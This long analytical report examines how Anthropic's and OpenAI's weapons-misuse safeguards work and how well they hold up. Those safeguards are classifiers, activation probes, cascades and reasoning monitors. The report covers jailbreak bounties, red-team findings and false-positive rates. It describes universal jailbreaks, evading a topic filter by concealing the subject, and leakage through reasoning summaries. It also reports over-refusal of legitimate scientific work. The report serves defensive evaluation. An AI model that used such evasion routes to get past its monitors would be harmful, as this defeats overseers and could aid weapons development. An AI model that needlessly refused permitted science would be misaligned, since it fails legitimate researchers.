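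Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on hard questions to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, and they expect the problem to shrink as models improve. This is encouraging, but the comparison held robustness at 20%, apparently a far more lenient setting than one that blocks 95% of attacks. It remains unclear how many fewer chemists a larger classifier would wrongly block at the stricter setting.

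### The public challenge and the first deployment

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers. Anthropic counts 339 participants who got the model to answer at least one of the challenge's eight questions, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

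This result qualifies both of the earlier ones. The bounty had absorbed a comparable number of hours without a universal jailbreak, but against a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The automated test had found no technique that answered every question, but its attacks could not adapt to the classifiers' responses as people can. (When Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* looks back on a bug bounty with one universal jailbreak, it apparently means this challenge, which had cash prizes.)

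Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In deployment, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses it found. Both points are fair, but a real attacker is not limited to seven days, and Anthropic can fix a weakness only if it notices the attack.

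In May 2025 Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with a new model, Claude Opus 4. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic said they were meant to prevent help with long, complete weapons processes, not to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. In its report on the deployment, Anthropic called false positives inevitable and said they fell significantly between research and production, but gave no rate. The report also provides for exempting vetted organisations from some of the blocking, with continued monitoring.

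Anthropic also kept paying people to attack the classifiers. An invitation-only bounty on an updated version ended that month, and the company moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Its tests before the launch had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and it says it found remedies for them. Further testing of a request check paired with a separate reply check found additional universal jailbreaks, and in January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published a redesign based on exchange classifiers.

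## Anthropic's two-stage system, 2026

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's guard checks in three steps and had people attack the system after each one. They replaced the separate request and reply checks with a single exchange classifier, put a smaller classifier in front of it to save computing, and then replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe. The final system uses about a thirtieth as much computing as the 2025 type of system and refuses about one query in 2,000. The evidence that each step also made the system harder to break is weaker, because the comparison of all four systems depends on only 21 successful attacks.

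### One check for the whole exchange

The 2025 design could miss harm that is recognisable only when the request and reply are read together. The 2026 system uses an exchange classifier that checks both together and repeats the check with each new batch of tokens in the reply. To save computation, the system stores its computations on the earlier text instead of repeating them for every batch.

The researchers' request checks had already learned to detect forbidden material as well as requests for it, so the checks worked as exchange classifiers without further changes or a new training method.

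For comparison, the researchers built their own version of the 2025 design, with a request check based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a reply check based on a smaller internal model. Both systems enforced rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. As in the 2025 bug bounty, participants looked for a single jailbreak that worked on a whole set of questions, this time eight instead of ten. An attack counted as a "high-risk" vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

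Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four of the attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did as well, and it took 100 hours.

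The two systems differed in model size as well as in whether one check read both the request and the reply. In the older design, a model smaller than Haiku read the replies, while in the new one a Haiku-sized model read both sides, which is why the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run. A larger model might have caught more attacks even if it had read only the replies. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to test a Haiku-sized model that read only the replies.

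### A smaller classifier in front

The researchers next built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier reads all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a second, larger classifier built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal testing. They set the larger classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone.

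The first classifier runs on every exchange and uses about a third as much compute as the second, which runs on a tenth of exchanges. If the second uses 1 unit each time it runs, the system averages about 0.43 units per exchange, with about 0.33 from the first stage and 0.1 from the second. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little more, so they turned to the first stage.

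The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade. The updated second classifier, with its more efficient software, would have cut compute to a third even if it had read all traffic, so cascading itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The two-stage system barely reduced refusals, which went from 0.038% of production queries to 0.036%, or two fewer in every 100,000. There was little reason for them to fall, because the new system added a screener that uses less compute but left the same kind of classifier making the final decision, at the same threshold on WildChat. Anthropic's announcement compared escalation to referring a request "to a manager" where the previous system might have refused it. That fairly describes how the second stage corrects the first stage's false alarms, but the single-classifier system already ran every request through the same kind of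 classifier as the second stage.

### Training a probe on the model's internal states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe takes the activations from all layers at token t, written ψₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results and a constant:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

The score zₜ is a logit, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −4 means about 2%.

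Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from the same family, would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so in training the researchers average the logit over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

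z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −4, the average is −3.25, which does not trigger an alarm, but 16 consecutive tokens that each score 2 do trigger one. In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows let more attacks succeed.

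The second change deals with a problem that also affected the 2025 reply check. Training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocuous paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe to score that paragraph at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's loss by how harmful the probe currently thinks the exchange is at that point:

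loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy and y is the label, as in the 2025 loss. Both sums run over all positions with a full window of 16 tokens. The weights add up to 1. They are nearly equal when the temperature τ is large, and almost all the weight goes to the highest score when τ is very small. The researchers used τ = 1.

In an invented exchange with only two scored positions, the opening has an average logit of −4 and a later passage has 3, so their weights are about 0.001 and 0.999. If the exchange is harmful, equal weights would give a loss of about 2.0, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as innocuous. The unequal weights cut the loss to about 0.05, so training puts little pressure on the probe to raise the opening's score. If the exchange is harmless, the 3 is a false alarm, and the loss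 is about 3.0 instead of the 1.5 that equal weights would give. The heavier penalty makes sense because a single false alarm can end the reply in deployment.

The new weights serve the same purpose as the running maximum in the 2025 training, but they spread the training signal over all the high-scoring positions. In the researchers' tests, the new loss did better than the running maximum, even when they introduced the maximum gradually. Averaging and weighting each helped alone, and combining them worked best.

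The researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, none of whose attempts had been used in training. With each check set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

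The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the check flagged it at any point in the reply, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all the checks refused the same share of general conversation. This difference matters a great deal to scientists, but the researchers give no figure for it.

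### Why a probe and a classifier miss different attacks

An added check helps less the more it repeats the first one's mistakes. Two separate classifiers may well miss the same disguised requests, because they process the same text, were trained on the same synthetic examples, and are both fairly small models from one company.

The probe uses the guarded model's activations. To answer a disguised request usefully, the model has to interpret it correctly, so its activations may reflect the request's meaning even when the words do not. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states. However, the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. It may have trouble distinguishing dangerous chemistry from harmless chemistry if the two produce similar activations, whereas a separate classifier can analyze the exchange closely enough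 to detect the difference. The probe's limitation would explain the extra flags on harmless science, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

Cunningham and colleagues found a lower correlation for the probe, even though it was trained on the same kind of data. They used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two checks rank the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. It does not directly measure whether the checks make the same mistakes, so two checks could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same difficult ones.

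The attack results are stronger evidence. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through clearly fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates every pair's results. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so the choice of weights can't explain much of their gain.

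It is less clear that the probe makes different errors because it reads internal states. Its activations came from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either separate classifier, so the different errors might partly reflect the larger model's better ability to interpret text. Testing a Sonnet 4 classifier that reads only the text would help settle this, though such a classifier would take too much compute to run on all traffic. The probe is attractive to a company in either case, because it uses a large model's abilities with almost no extra compute.

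### The production system

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system adds the two scores (logits), weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. The probe's score therefore still affects the final decision after escalation. If the threshold for the combined score were zero, for example, an exchange with a probe score of 3 would be cleared only if the classifier scored it below about −3.7.

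Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow" deployment, which recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. At those rates, the classifier would release about 109 of every 110 exchanges it examined. The researchers do not report whether users would have noticed a delay in the released exchanges.

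Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows, with the cost of their version of the 2025 design set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate request and reply checks) | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
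| Production system (probe, then probe and classifier) | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

If the updated classifier read all traffic, it would use about 50 units of computing on this scale, a third of the earlier exchange classifier's 150. Running it on 5.5% of traffic should use about 2.8 units, most of the 3.5 total. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to computing if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers it published in 2025.

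### What 21 successful attacks can show

The vulnerability rates are imprecise because they are based on counts of only 13, 2, 5 and 1. If participants find vulnerabilities independently and at a steady average rate, the number found in a test follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding n vulnerabilities is then e^(−μ)μⁿ/n!, where μ is the expected number. A 95% interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a count of 1, it runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing the ends of each interval by the number of attempts gives the intervals for the rates below.

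| System | Found | Attempts | 95% interval per 1,000 attempts | Guarded model | Bounty terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 | Claude Opus 4 | Original |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 | Claude Opus 4 | Revised |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Revised |

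All four intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the counts directly. If the previous generation and the exchange classifier had the same true rate, chance would split the 15 vulnerabilities found in their two tests at least this favourably for the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the previous generation and the production system. It gives about 50% for the cascade and the production system, so the production system's lower rate is no evidence that the probe improved on the cascade.

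Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.008 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the previous generation. If both generations were equally hard to break, a result this favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The data moderately support the claim that exchange classifiers as a group are harder to break than separate request and reply checks, but are not enough to rank the three newer systems. If the true rates for the exchange classifier and the production system were 0.00885 and 0.00505 per thousand, a test would need roughly seven million attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

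Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the Poisson calculation assumes that discoveries are independent. Discoveries tend to cluster, since someone who finds one successful attack can often find a related one.

The intervals also don't account for differences in how the tests were run. No two tests used both the same guarded model and the same bounty terms. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers. The 2025 results support this view, since refusal training alone had stopped few of the attacks that could work. A more capable guarded model might still give fuller answers once an attack gets through.

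Anthropic changed the bounty terms before testing the cascade. It raised the maximum payment to $35,000, increased the rewards for attacks that worked on nearly all questions, and reduced them for less general attacks. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading rubrics, for practice. Participants no longer had to spend usage credits. Practice material and larger prizes probably made each attempt more effective, but free access may have encouraged more careless attempts, which would lower the rate per thousand. There is no good way to estimate the net effect.

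The researchers also measured how quickly participants broke each system. The production system's one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be less than a single recorded time, even if the systems are equally strong. Serious vulnerabilities in the cascade took slightly longer to find on average, at 33 hours.

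### Universal jailbreaks inside and outside the bounty

Anthropic announced that no participant had found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. This is true in a strict sense, since no attack produced answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak early in their paper as one that works consistently on a majority of questions. The one serious vulnerability seems to meet that definition, since it produced answers to at least six of the eight questions at half detail.

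The researchers make a weaker claim about the cascade, that no single attack got it to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

That footnote is also a reason for caution about the production system. The bounty for the cascade involved almost three times as many attempts as the later one, yet its participants did not find what the experts found. A clean result in a bounty shows that a system is hard to break for the kind of people who take part, using the tools available to them. A well-funded attacker would probably be more like the outside experts. Anthropic had the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's equivalent and the research organisation FAR.AI attack various versions, but the paper gives no separate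 results for them.

### The fall in refusals

The most widely publicised figure, an 87% drop in refusals from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05% for the new system, compares two different measures. The original classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries that the new classifiers flagged in a month, under rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

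The paper gives a closer comparison. The previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and tested refused 0.073% of production queries, so the production system's 0.050% is a reduction of about a third. Even if the publicised figures were comparable, more than nine-tenths of the drop would have been from 0.38% to 0.073%, before the researchers introduced the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The production system refused more queries than the cascade did, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

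Small differences between these rates may not mean much, because the traffic differed too. The rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, except the production system's, which the researchers describe as coming from the month-long shadow run. The systems guarded different models, whose users may ask different things. Anthropic could also have halved any of these rates just by raising a threshold, so a fall in refusals is an improvement only if resistance to attack has not weakened, and the bounties are only a rough test of that.

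In the paper, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system refused, though Anthropic describes it as refusals "on harmless queries". The researchers do not report checking how many of the refused queries were harmless, and some refusals were presumably correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier invented example, and the system caught all of them, a fifth of its refusals would be correct and the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. If far fewer queries were harmful, nearly every refusal would be a mistake. Anthropic could estimate the proportion by having specialists review a sample of the flagged exchanges.

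### Where the refusals fall

The production system's overall refusal rate of 0.05% matches the earlier invented example, in which biologists sent 1% of the traffic and received every refusal, so the system refused 5% of their requests. At that 5% rate, someone who sends 20 queries would have about a 64% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent. The refusal rate within a field is R × c/s, where R is the overall refusal rate, c is the field's share of refusals and s is its share of traffic. If biologists received only half the refusals, their rate would be 2.5%. If they received all the refusals but sent 5% of the traffic, it would be 1%. These shares are assumptions, because Cunningham and colleagues do not break down production refusals by subject.

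They do give a reason to expect some concentration, because the probe flags harmless science more often. In the production system, the probe selects which exchanges go to the classifier and then contributes slightly more than half of the final score, so the classifier can only partly correct this tendency. The delay and extra scrutiny could be more concentrated than the refusals. The probe escalates 5.5% of all traffic, so it could escalate every query in a field that makes up 1% of traffic, and most escalations would still come from other subjects.

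Later evidence also suggests that false alarms can accumulate in one field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to a newer model's checks cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, mainly by diverting fewer everyday questions about health and education.

### The same design in later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended the two-stage design from weapons to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the classifier's verdict with the probe's. The company's existing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons remain in place.

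Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on different material from the 2025 classifiers, which had started from written rules and synthetic examples. It began with a set of harmful cyber exchanges, expanded it to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks from automated testing tools. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form. Anthropic also designed the checks to block work that could help either attackers or defenders, so the 0.05% refusal rate measured for the weapons rules doesn't show how often the same design refuses security professionals.

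Bounty participants and specialists again got different results when they tested the cyber version. In a public bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier and a similar probe. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks, both of them simpler tasks. Anthropic notes that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. By the same Poisson calculation as before, finding no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.037 per thousand. That upper limit is twice the rate measured for the previous generation of weapons classifiers, although the tasks and the definition of success differed.

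The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber checks. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. In about two more days, they extended it to several steps of some longer tasks, but they could not reliably complete whole ones. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to rank Fable 5 against other models. The results still show that skilled testers could quickly get some harmful answers from a system that had held up well in a bounty, and that the checks guarded against long tasks considerably better than against single replies.

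Anthropic kept the two stages for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the classifiers caught every harmful example in an internal test of coverage. They blocked less defensive work than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's, a less capable model in this field. Anthropic attributes the remaining false alarms partly to its choice of a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills, so refusals can rise from one model to the next even as the classifiers improve.

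Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions they produced a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, but Anthropic reports that a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The company expects such a model could do about as well alone. If so, the checks failed to prevent an exploit, but the testers got little from Fable 5.1 that they could not have obtained elsewhere.

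In June, the probe was described as escalating traffic it flagged as suspicious. The September description also changes this to traffic flagged as "cyber related", which may be only a change of wording. If the system did change, the first stage now filters exchanges by subject, and the separate classifier must do more to determine whether they are dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues had distinguished their first stage from OpenAI's in exactly this respect, since OpenAI's sorts traffic by topic.

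## OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, with a two-stage guard check for biology. A fast classifier, the topic filter, flags everything about biology. A reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering) then assesses how dangerous the reply is and whether the user may see it. Unlike Anthropic's 2026 cascade, which escalates only exchanges that already look harmful, OpenAI's system sends nearly every biology question to the second stage, however ordinary.

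In OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard examples, the reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI has since built a similar pair of checks for cybersecurity. Its reports on two models from spring 2026 describe the monitors but give no newer error rates.

### From subject to category

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the agent, describes a system that scans all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final reply. When the topic filter detects biology, the reasoning monitor classifies the reply under a category, if any applies, in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. The category determines whether the system may show the reply.

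| Level | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons processes and unlikely to have a legitimate use | No help | No help |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, propagation, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent | No detailed, actionable help | Detailed answers |
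| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work or obtain materials | Answers | Answers |

OpenAI acknowledges that the middle level includes work on vaccines and medicines. When the system withholds a detailed protocol from a vaccine researcher, it is working as OpenAI intended, so the block is not a false positive. A false-positive rate would include only blocks on low-risk biology and other permitted content, so it would understate how much the safeguards hinder legitimate scientists.

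The last column describes a trusted-access programme that OpenAI was building for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. Before admitting a customer, OpenAI considers their security and biosafety controls and their intended use of the model. Sorting replies into categories suits this arrangement because a reply that the monitor puts in a given category can be blocked for one customer and allowed for another.

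OpenAI applied these safeguards because it had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, its term for the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had this ability and called the decision precautionary.

### Filtering by subject or by harm

Recognising that a text concerns biology is easier than judging whether it is dangerous, so a small classifier can do it with few misses. OpenAI also doesn't have to retrain the topic filter when it changes its view of which biology is dangerous, because only the reasoning monitor applies the taxonomy.

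The disadvantage of a topic filter is that clearing a harmless biology question depends almost entirely on the second stage. In a cascade that looks for harm at both stages, a harmless request has two chances to be cleared. Suppose the first stage flags 20% of harmless biology questions and the second flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.2% of those questions. If the first stage is instead a topic filter that flags 96% of biology questions, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.96%, almost five times as many. Among biology questions, a flag from the topic filter has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because harmless questions are about as likely to be flagged as dangerous ones.

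The topic filter clears nearly all requests about other subjects, so the reasoning monitor never examines them. Biologists therefore bear a larger share of the delays and mistaken blocks than they do in Anthropic's system, where the activation probe can clear their routine questions.

The reasoning monitor also has more content to check. OpenAI's filter has a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for detecting biology content, not harm. If 5% of traffic concerned biology, the filter would escalate about 6.5% of all traffic (0.05 × 0.960 / 0.737), and about a quarter of the escalated traffic would be unrelated to biology. Checking this unrelated traffic takes computing time, but the reasoning monitor should let almost all of it through.

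As in any cascade, the second check runs only on exchanges that the first one flags, so an attacker could try to conceal the subject. The attacker would have to conceal it in both the request and the reply, because the system scans both.

### What the error rates measure

OpenAI tested the two checks separately, and also tested how well the model kept to the rules without them.

| Part tested | Test material | Result |
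|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Prompts and replies representing production traffic, with synthetic labels for biology or other subjects | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Challenging prompts and replies, labelled by biology experts | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |
| Model alone | Prompts from expert red-teamers | Safe reply to 0.879 |
| Model alone | Adversarial prompts resembling production traffic | Safe reply to 0.969 |

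Multiplying the two recalls (0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80) does not give the share of dangerous content that the cascade catches, because the two figures apply to different material and the monitor does not do equally well on everything the filter sends it. The filter's recall is an average over all biology content, most of which is presumably harmless and openly worded. The monitor's recall comes from examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology.

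Someone who asked plainly for help with a weapon would probably have less than a 20% chance of getting past both checks. A skilled attacker might have a better chance, because the topic filter's test did not focus on attempts to hide the subject. The system also checks several points in each turn of the conversation, so it may catch in the reply what it missed in the request. This raises the catch rate, but the size of the increase can't be calculated from the two recalls.

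The monitor's precision is also hard to apply to everyday use. For every 100 dangerous examples in the test, it correctly flagged about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate depends on how many harmless examples the test contained, which OpenAI does not report. If there were 100 harmless examples for every 100 dangerous ones, the rate would be about 46%, and if there were 400, it would be about 11%.

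Ordinary biology questions are easier to classify than these examples, so the false-positive rate in deployment should be much lower. Precision could also be lower, because few exchanges in ordinary traffic are dangerous.

OpenAI says in a footnote that it put "safety first by optimizing for high recall", even if that lowered precision, and that its safeguards "will sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". It set the topic filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. Where experts disagree about what is dangerous, it expected unnecessary refusals to be more likely than leaks. The reasoning monitor still missed about one in six of the dangerous examples in its test.

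The scores for the model alone count both a refusal and a safely general answer as success. o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High in biology, scored 0.779 on the experts' prompts and 0.905 on the production-like ones. ChatGPT agent did better, failing on 12.1% and 3.1% respectively, and protection against those prompts would depend on the monitors. Multiplying 12.1% by the cascade's supposed miss rate of 20% suggests that about 2.4% of the experts' prompts would succeed. This estimate is even less reliable than the 0.80, because the prompts that get past the model's training may well be the best disguised, and so the hardest for the monitors to catch.

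### Expert testers and novices

To test the combined safeguards, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They used early versions of the monitors and tried to score highly on rubrics that represented steps towards a weapon. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious about harmless biology.

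Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the weakness or manually reviewed the content and decided that its rules allowed it. It does not say how many submissions were in each group, so the number of real failures could be up to 16.

The figures of 16 and 25 out of 179 are not error rates, because the testers submitted only the conversations they found noteworthy and OpenAI does not report how many they had in total. Their main task was to find dangerous replies, so they probably left some needless refusals unreported. The 25 cases still show that specialists repeatedly ran into over-refusal.

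The research organisation FAR.AI also tested the agent for 40 hours and found three ways past some of the layers, though none past all of them. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

Over four rounds, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. It had access to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's unpublished rules, and an outsider without that access would have found such attacks harder to develop. OpenAI says it patched all seven, but this does not show how many undiscovered attacks remain.

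OpenAI also acknowledges that forbidden material could briefly appear in the reasoning summaries and record of steps that the user sees while the agent works, even if the system then blocks the final reply. Tests of final replies would miss this leakage. OpenAI considers the summaries unlikely to be detailed enough to enable harm, but gives no measurement.

People can also assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. OpenAI considers this risk low because of an experiment in which novices took hour-long quizzes about one toxin and one bacterium. On the toxin quiz, novices who used the AI agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those who had only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the bacterium quiz, the averages were 36.9% with the AI agent and 37.8% without it.

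OpenAI had enough participants to detect an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, which it considered large. Its test of whether the improvement exceeded that size gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, so the opposite test, of whether the improvement was smaller, would give about 0.05 and 0.01. This is fair evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a moderate one. The experiment is weaker evidence about gradual leakage, because OpenAI says a real attacker would need to keep probing the model for weeks or months.

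### Safe completion

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed how the model itself responds to sensitive requests. Developers had usually trained models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request was allowed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says this approach works well for openly malicious requests but poorly when the user's intent is unclear, especially in dual-use fields. For example, a student and someone planning harm could ask the same question about a virus in the same words.

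Safe completion trains the model to answer as helpfully as the safety rules allow, so its reply no longer depends on a guess about who is asking. If a student asks how laboratories weaken a virus for a vaccine, the model can explain the principle and why it works but leave out the protocol. Someone with bad intentions who asks the same question gets the same general explanation, which OpenAI's taxonomy rates as low-risk.

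The model controls how much detail it gives, and the reasoning monitor blocks the reply if it contains too much. Because the monitor classifies the reply, a general answer to a worrying question can go through. If the model keeps its answers general enough, the monitor blocks fewer replies and more people get at least a partial answer.

Safe completion also makes part of the harm to legitimate users harder to detect. A virologist who needs a protocol but gets an overview is missing most of what they wanted, even though neither the model nor the monitor refused the request. Refusal rates don't count this loss or the weaker answers from a fallback model. To measure the loss, a company would have to ask specialists whether the replies were detailed enough for their work.

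OpenAI reports that safe completion made replies safer, particularly on dual-use questions, and substantially more helpful overall. On the two biology test sets from the ChatGPT agent card, the GPT-5 reasoning model replied safely to 92.1% of the experts' prompts and 95.7% of the production-like ones. An older reasoning model, o3, scored 82.9% and 89.9%. ChatGPT agent scored 96.9% on the production-like prompts, slightly higher than GPT-5. OpenAI had already trained the agent to answer some dual-use questions at a general level, so comparing it with GPT-5 does not isolate the effect of safe completion.

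People who tried to get weapons help from both GPT-5 and o3 judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons (95% interval 53% to 67%). When red-teamers instead tried to score as highly as possible on ten rubrics, the two models' scores were fairly similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more. GPT-5 therefore seems modestly safer than o3 against determined experts.

### The same monitors on GPT-5

OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5's reasoning models but did not retest their recall and precision. It did commission new attacks, and the results give some idea of how training and monitoring work together.

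In one campaign, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most contained some forbidden material, but OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon. OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three.

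A larger campaign on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company, produced 277 high-quality reports from 28,367 attempts, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups of related jailbreaks and examined ten from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and attributed the other two to grading mistakes.

This looks much better than the recall of 0.838, but the tests differ. Apparently these attackers didn't have to get past the monitor's block to file a report, so they had little reason to adapt their successful prompts to it. The sample is also small. Even if the 58 attacks were independent, finding no misses would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. They came from only six groups of jailbreaks, so they provide less information than 58 independent attacks would.

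Testers who tried to get past every layer had some success. FAR.AI found a possible way past the whole system in 80 hours, but the method made the answers substantially worse. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's training without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the replies from all of these jailbreaks except one, which evaded every layer. OpenAI was patching that weakness when it published the card.

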